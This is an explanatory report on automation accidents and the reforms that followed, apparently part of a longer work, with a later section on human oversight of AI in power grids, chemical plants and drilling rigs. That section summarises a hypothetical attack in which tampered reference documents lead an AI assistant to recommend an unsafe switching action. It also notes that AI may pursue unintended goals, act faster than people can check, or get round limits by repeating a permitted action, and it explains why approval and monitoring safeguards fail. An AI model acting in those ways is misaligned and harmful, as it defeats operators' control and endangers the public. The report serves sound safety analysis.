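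A 2022 federal rule covers valves on large pipelines that carry gas or hazardous liquids over long distances. New and fully replaced lines generally need valves that close automatically or by remote control, and the company must close them within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The rule would have done little for the Merrimack Valley because it does not cover the local networks that supply homes. The valve requirements would also have saved little time on Line 6B, where almost all the delay came before staff accepted that there was a leak. The rule therefore also requires procedures for investigating warning signs, such as a sudden unexplained fall in pressure.

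The reforms after the Merrimack Valley fires relied less on the distant controller. In December 2018, Massachusetts passed a law that requires a professional engineer to approve plans for gas work that could endanger the public. Columbia Gas rebuilt the damaged network at higher pressure with a regulator at each building, so a fault at one station no longer directly raises the gas pressure at people's stoves.

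In 2020 Congress ordered stronger national protection against excess pressure. The law is named after Leonel Rondon, the young man who died in Lawrence. It requires companies to have a qualified person who monitors the pressure during certain construction work and can shut off the gas. The pipeline regulator proposed detailed rules in 2023. Companies are not bound by the proposed rules, but they can act without waiting for them.

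Accidents of this kind are too rare for their number to show yet how well these measures work. The ones in El Paso and the Merrimack Valley, which had nearly the same cause, were 41 years apart. Government regulators could learn more from less serious events by tracking how often a network exceeds its permitted pressure during construction and how long crews take to isolate the faulty station. An extra pressure regulator or shut-off device also needs testing, and one that closes by mistake can leave thousands of homes without heat.

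### New limits on MCAS

In November 2020 the FAA ordered airlines to install redesigned flight-control software before the 737 MAX could return to service. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and a difference of more than 5.5 degrees disables it for the rest of the flight. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so the new logic would have disabled MCAS on both.

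If both sensors show a high angle, MCAS can activate only once for that event. It also can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. The FAA made the sensor disagreement alert standard and required simulator training on MCAS. Compliance is unusually easy to enforce because an aircraft without the required changes isn't allowed to carry passengers.

*Models of Human-Automation Systems*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, provides a way to judge the redesign without waiting for another accident. It diagrams the trim system as a set of states, such as "motor engaged" and "motor disengaged", and lists the events that move the system from one state to another. Its simplest example is a reading lamp with a switch that sometimes fails to latch, so the person pressing it cannot tell in advance whether the light will come on.

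Pilots of the original 737 MAX similarly could not predict what pulling back on the column would do, because it stopped other automatic nose-down trim but not MCAS, and no display showed which system was moving the stabilizer. Barshi and colleagues found a second inconsistency in that pushing forward always stopped nose-up trim, while pulling back only sometimes stopped nose-down trim. Even a display showing when MCAS was active would not have resolved this. Their third concern was that repeated MCAS activations could overpower the column without warning.

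Limiting MCAS to one activation removes the third problem. The limit alone does not make the column behave consistently, but this matters less if the pilot can always overpower MCAS. The redesign also leaves some of the distractions the two crews faced. A single faulty sensor can still set off a false stick-shaker warning, so Canadian and European regulators approved a procedure for silencing it by pulling a circuit breaker. Europe's regulator also got Boeing to commit to developing an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

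A safe record takes time to become convincing because sensor failures are rare. At KNKT's estimate of one failure per million flight hours, the fleet would need to fly 3 million hours to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − e⁻³, for an expected number of 3 and assuming failures occur independently). At the rate of one per 10 million hours suggested by the longer record of all 737s, it would need 30 million. If the changes worked when a sensor failed, the evidence would probably appear only in maintenance records, as a failed sensor and a disabled MCAS.

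### A clearer rule for collision warnings

The rule change after Überlingen gave the automation more authority. Under international procedures in force since November 2003, pilots should follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over. This removes the ambiguity the Tupolev's crew found in their manual, but crews must still respond correctly within seconds.

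Designers therefore made a later version of the software, TCAS 7.1, better at detecting when two aircraft are still converging because one crew is flying opposite to its instruction. The software can then reverse the other crew's instruction. European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015.

Compliance is easier to study among pilots than in most control rooms, because flight recorders can store both the instruction and the pilots' response. Collisions are too rare to be a direct measure of the rule change's effect, and one that happened afterward had a different cause. In September 2006, a business jet and a Gol Boeing 737 collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The jet's transponder, the radio device that TCAS depends on, had stopped transmitting without its crew noticing. Neither crew received a warning, so the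 rule about which instruction to obey did not apply.

### Faster voltage control in Spain

Spain's operators needed equipment that could act faster than they could decide. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the expert panel's recommended solutions as technologically ready to deploy. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel recommended that grid operators keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve for sudden voltage changes and set suitable alarms for them. It also recommended that they apply the common European voltage range and check that protection devices do not disconnect plants too early.

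The panel's recommendation on automatic reactors is weaker than one might expect from the evidence. Despite the reactors that had stood unused, the panel recommended only that authorities analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Each country can therefore keep switching reactors by hand for now.

Spain has acted on some of the other problems. In June 2025 the CNMC approved rules that allow wind and solar plants to control voltage. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also scheduled more conventional plants to keep the voltage steady, which is quicker than building new equipment but costs more to run. Enlit reports that in March 2026 the company itself said many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or under way.

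A plant that is allowed to control voltage may still do it badly. The panel found that generators in Spain had missed their reactive power targets before 28 April as well, so the new rules need checks on each plant's actual response. The effect of the rules should be easier to measure than that of most reforms in this field, because Red Eléctrica records voltages continuously. It could publish, for the periods before and after each rule change, how many minutes each substation spends above 420 kilovolts and how often the voltage rises steeply.

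Automatic reactors would need connection and disconnection thresholds far enough apart to prevent repeated switching. Suppose a 100-Mvar reactor lowers the voltage by 2 kilovolts, connects at 420 kilovolts and disconnects at 419. When the voltage reaches 420, the reactor connects and lowers it to 418, so the reactor disconnects. The voltage returns to 420 and the cycle repeats. A disconnection threshold of 416 would prevent this, but several reactors responding to the same rise could still overshoot together. Operators would also have to know which reactors were in automatic mode and what each would do next.

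## Do AI systems in control rooms raise the same problem?

The automation in the accidents described so far followed rules that engineers had written. Investigators could look up a relay's limit, or the conditions that activated MCAS, and explain why the system had acted. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data, which makes that behaviour harder for supervisors to predict and may make it harder for investigators to explain.

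People who supervise AI still need accurate information, enough time, a way to intervene and knowledge of who has control authority. How hard these are to get depends largely on what the AI does.

### What AI does in infrastructure

Some AI systems only forecast or advise, while others guide an operator through a procedure or control equipment directly. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists monitoring, decision support, detection of unusual readings and predictive maintenance (estimating when equipment will fail) as uses of AI. Drones and robots also inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms. Sharma and Pursiainen favour full automation mainly for routine operation and for tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.

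General-purpose systems such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can take on other work. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how these systems can sort alerts, summarise incidents and help train operators. It also warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, for example to troubleshoot equipment. Managers may then believe a person is making the decisions when that person is following a chatbot.

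Both papers draw mainly on published literature, so they are a better guide to the kinds of AI in infrastructure than to how common each kind is.

An AI system can gain control authority even if it only gives advice. An operator who has no time to check a recommendation, or does not feel qualified to, will probably accept it. The AI then determines what the plant does, although a person gives the command. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in EU institutions, recommends that organisations treat a system as automated if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting reoffending that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers made the final decisions about suspects, but they frequently followed the tool.

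### Nominal and effective control in the CSIRO review

Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and sorted them into five kinds of risk, including control authority. They conclude that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident, and they give four reasons. Operators may trust the AI too much. The AI may pursue the goal its designers specified in a way they did not intend, or pursue a different goal when conditions differ from those in its training. It may also act faster than people can check.

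They illustrate this with a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident records and notes about the grid's layout. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, short of time and overloaded with alerts, accepts it because it looks like the usual procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information.

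This operator could refuse the advice but has no sign that it is wrong, much like the Osage operator who trusted a false water level at Taum Sauk. A false level is easier to catch than bad advice, because staff can compare it with a second gauge. A recommendation may come with a convincing explanation, and checking it can take as long as working out the answer from scratch.

Grid failures can spread quickly without AI, as when conventional relays blacked out much of north-eastern America in seven minutes and Spain in seconds. Thapa and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they call the gap between machine speed and human oversight a qualitatively new challenge, and compare AI failures with physical failures that spread over hours and leave operators time to respond. The newer difficulty is predicting what a trained model will do.

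The review has the least evidence on how AI failures spread from one system to another. Only 23 sources covered this, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attackers and defenders. Thapa and colleagues say the evidence is sparse because such failures are hard to observe. They also caution that their counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often incidents happen.

The most familiar route they describe is a common mode failure among companies that depend on the same model. Suppose ten utilities each expect 1,000 MW of demand. If they share a forecasting model and an update makes its forecasts 5 per cent too low, they will be short by 500 MW in total. If each used its own model, with a typical error of 50 MW that was equally likely to be high or low, some errors would cancel out and the typical combined error would be about 158 MW (50 × √10).

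### An experiment with paper, screen and AI guidance

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested control-room aids on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. The first of four groups had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second group also had alarm priorities, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus an AI system.

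The AI detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and displayed a short list of steps adapted to the plant's state. It combined reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and observing the results, with a probability model the researchers had built from expert knowledge.

Two of the three scenarios involved a fault that threatened the pressure in a methanol tank. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when a field worker would supposedly have repaired the fault.

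| Added aid | Effect in the two tank faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Few differences | Fewer participants failed |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response in one of the faults | No clear gain |
| AI guidance | Faster reaction and recovery in both | No clear gain |

The AI helped participants fix the simpler faults sooner and made the consequences of one fault less severe. But it did not significantly reduce participants' failure rate in any scenario. In the alarm flood, where people most needed help, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

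A simple list of alarm priorities may have helped more there than the AI did, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran 31 statistical tests comparing the groups with and without priorities, and one or two would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The lower failure rate with priorities had a p-value of 0.034, so it could be one of them. The evidence for faster recovery with AI is much stronger, with p-values that round to zero.

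*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants from the same experiment, some with on-screen procedures alone and some with AI as well. Those with AI reported a lower workload and acted faster, but scored lower on average for situational awareness (how well they understood what was happening). The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the benefits, which does not match its detailed results. The combination of faster work and poorer understanding resembles the trade-off in earlier laboratory studies of automation.

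Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants with AI hardly used it, preferring the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they ran short of time. Others tried to follow both the procedures and the AI, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none managed to ignore the other alarms.

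The researchers recommend hiding the AI's suggestions until operators ask for them, so that operators use their own judgement first. This might protect their understanding of the plant, but it would also lose some of the early warning that probably made the AI useful in the simpler scenarios.

A larger limitation is that the study tested only good advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as close to ideal and measured participants' errors by their distance from those suggestions. The experiment can therefore show how much good advice helps, but not whether operators would notice bad advice. The participants also had only an hour of training, and experienced operators might have handled the alarms and the AI differently.

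Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict which participants would fail in the alarm flood, using records of their actions and the state of the plant, and report 95.8 per cent accuracy. They suggest that a future system could step in when it predicts failure, in some cases by asking for approval to automate the recovery. Operators would then receive the request when they were most overloaded and least able to judge it.

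### Automated drilling and a safer handover

On an automated drilling rig, the driller's job shifts from controlling the drill to monitoring a system that controls it. In 2026, Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, published an article about research into this shift by NORCE, a Norwegian research institute. Rodica Mihai, a senior researcher at NORCE, uses "autonomous" for systems that can make their own decisions in complex situations instead of only following predefined rules.

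She and her colleagues describe three hypothetical scenarios. In one, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. In another, an AI system manages the pressure in the well, and the operator has lost track of the situation because the basis for the system's decisions is hard to see. In the third, a language model writes a drilling plan with errors, and the people using it do not understand the model's limits. In all three, a failure of information would leave the driller with only nominal control.

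NORCE proposes Safe Mode Management as a remedy: when something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state and holds it while the operator works out what is wrong. The pilots of Air France 447 had no such pause when their autopilot disconnected. Safe Mode Management also avoids the choice between full automation and full manual control that Woods and Sarter criticised.

The method depends on having a safe state to move to. A drilling crew can often stop and hold the well steady, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and the Spanish grid could not reach a stable state once the large trips had begun. The system also has to detect that something is wrong. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, because many have no mechanism to do so even when they detect high uncertainty.

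Mihai expects rigs to combine systems from several suppliers, and these systems may assess the same situation differently. She wants software that flags such disagreements. Such software might have exposed the conflicting height readings on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.

### Approval, interruption and fixed limits

Proposals for overseeing AI mostly combine three safeguards. A person can approve each action in advance, monitor the system with the power to interrupt it, or set limits it cannot exceed. The working test gives a different result for each safeguard.

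| Safeguard | Information | Time | Means | Knowledge of who holds authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Good only if the person can check the advice independently | Enough if the process can wait | Refusal works if doing nothing is safe | Clear, unless people approve by habit |
| Monitoring with a right to interrupt | The person must notice the error unprompted | Short, because the action has begun | Needs a stop command that leaves the process safe | Can become unclear during handovers |
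| Fixed limits | Designers must know the danger in advance | No human reaction needed | The limit works automatically | Clear if operators can see which limits apply |

Requiring a person's approval before anything happens is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people often approve wrong suggestions. EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

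Requiring approval can also create a queue. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check each request. A few requests arrive every hour on a normal day, but 60 arrive within ten minutes during a disturbance. The operator can check 20 of them in that time and needs another 20 minutes to clear the remaining 40. An operator who approves everything at a glance to keep up avoids the delay but is no longer checking the requests.

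Monitoring avoids the queue but relies on someone noticing an error while the system is already acting. EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A car that has not detected a truck will not alert the driver to it, so the driver has to see the danger and realise that the car is not responding. EDPS adds that some operators hesitate to overrule a system even when they can, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

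Fixed limits suit actions that happen too fast for a person to approve or interrupt. They work best when enforced outside the AI. The water tank's second float, for example, would stop the pump whether a simple controller or a neural network was running it. Limits can still be badly chosen, as the relay settings in Spain were. An AI could also get around its limits by repeating a permitted action, as MCAS did.

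When an automatic limit acts within milliseconds, whoever chose the limit has control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a slower kind of supervision, "systemic oversight", in which specialists look for patterns in a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. This may be the only human oversight that can change the outcome of fast processes.

Thapa and colleagues recommend combining safeguards through "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, limited connections to other systems and a way to undo its changes, and needs human approval for some actions. In their hypothetical grid company, these limits could stop a bad recommendation from reaching other tools even if the operator accepted it.

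Sharma and Pursiainen match each safeguard to a type of task. They suggest human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after an outage, and human monitoring for steady operation. In a crisis, they suggest that people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. This is a sensible starting point, but an incident can move quickly from one category to another. Spain's grid went from apparently steady operation to collapse in under 90 seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that systems may need to switch between safeguards, but every switch would be a mode change that operators could miss, as the crews of Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214 did.

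### What European law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital systems and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the Act allows full automation but calls for oversight measures such as built-in constraints that the system cannot override, a system that responds to its operator, and overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

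These requirements cover much of the working test, but they do not specify how much time an overseer must have. A company could give a trained operator a working stop button and the authority to press it, yet run a process that ends before anyone can react. A regulator might well find such oversight inadequate, but Sharma and Pursiainen note that laws of this kind rarely set out the details. The definition may leave another gap, because a tool that only advises operators might not count as a safety component, even if they follow its advice closely.

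Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Technical standards offer more detail in the meantime, although companies are generally free to ignore them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses how to keep AI-controlled equipment safe with safety functions that do not use AI. ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, covers whether people can observe an AI system, how control passes between them and the system, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify that people can control it.

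A company could test how long its operators need without waiting for the law. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the whole interval from the first unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, including the time operators need to confirm an alert, understand it and get permission to act. If software detects a fault in two seconds but the control room takes ten minutes to respond, the process has to run safely for at least ten minutes and two seconds.
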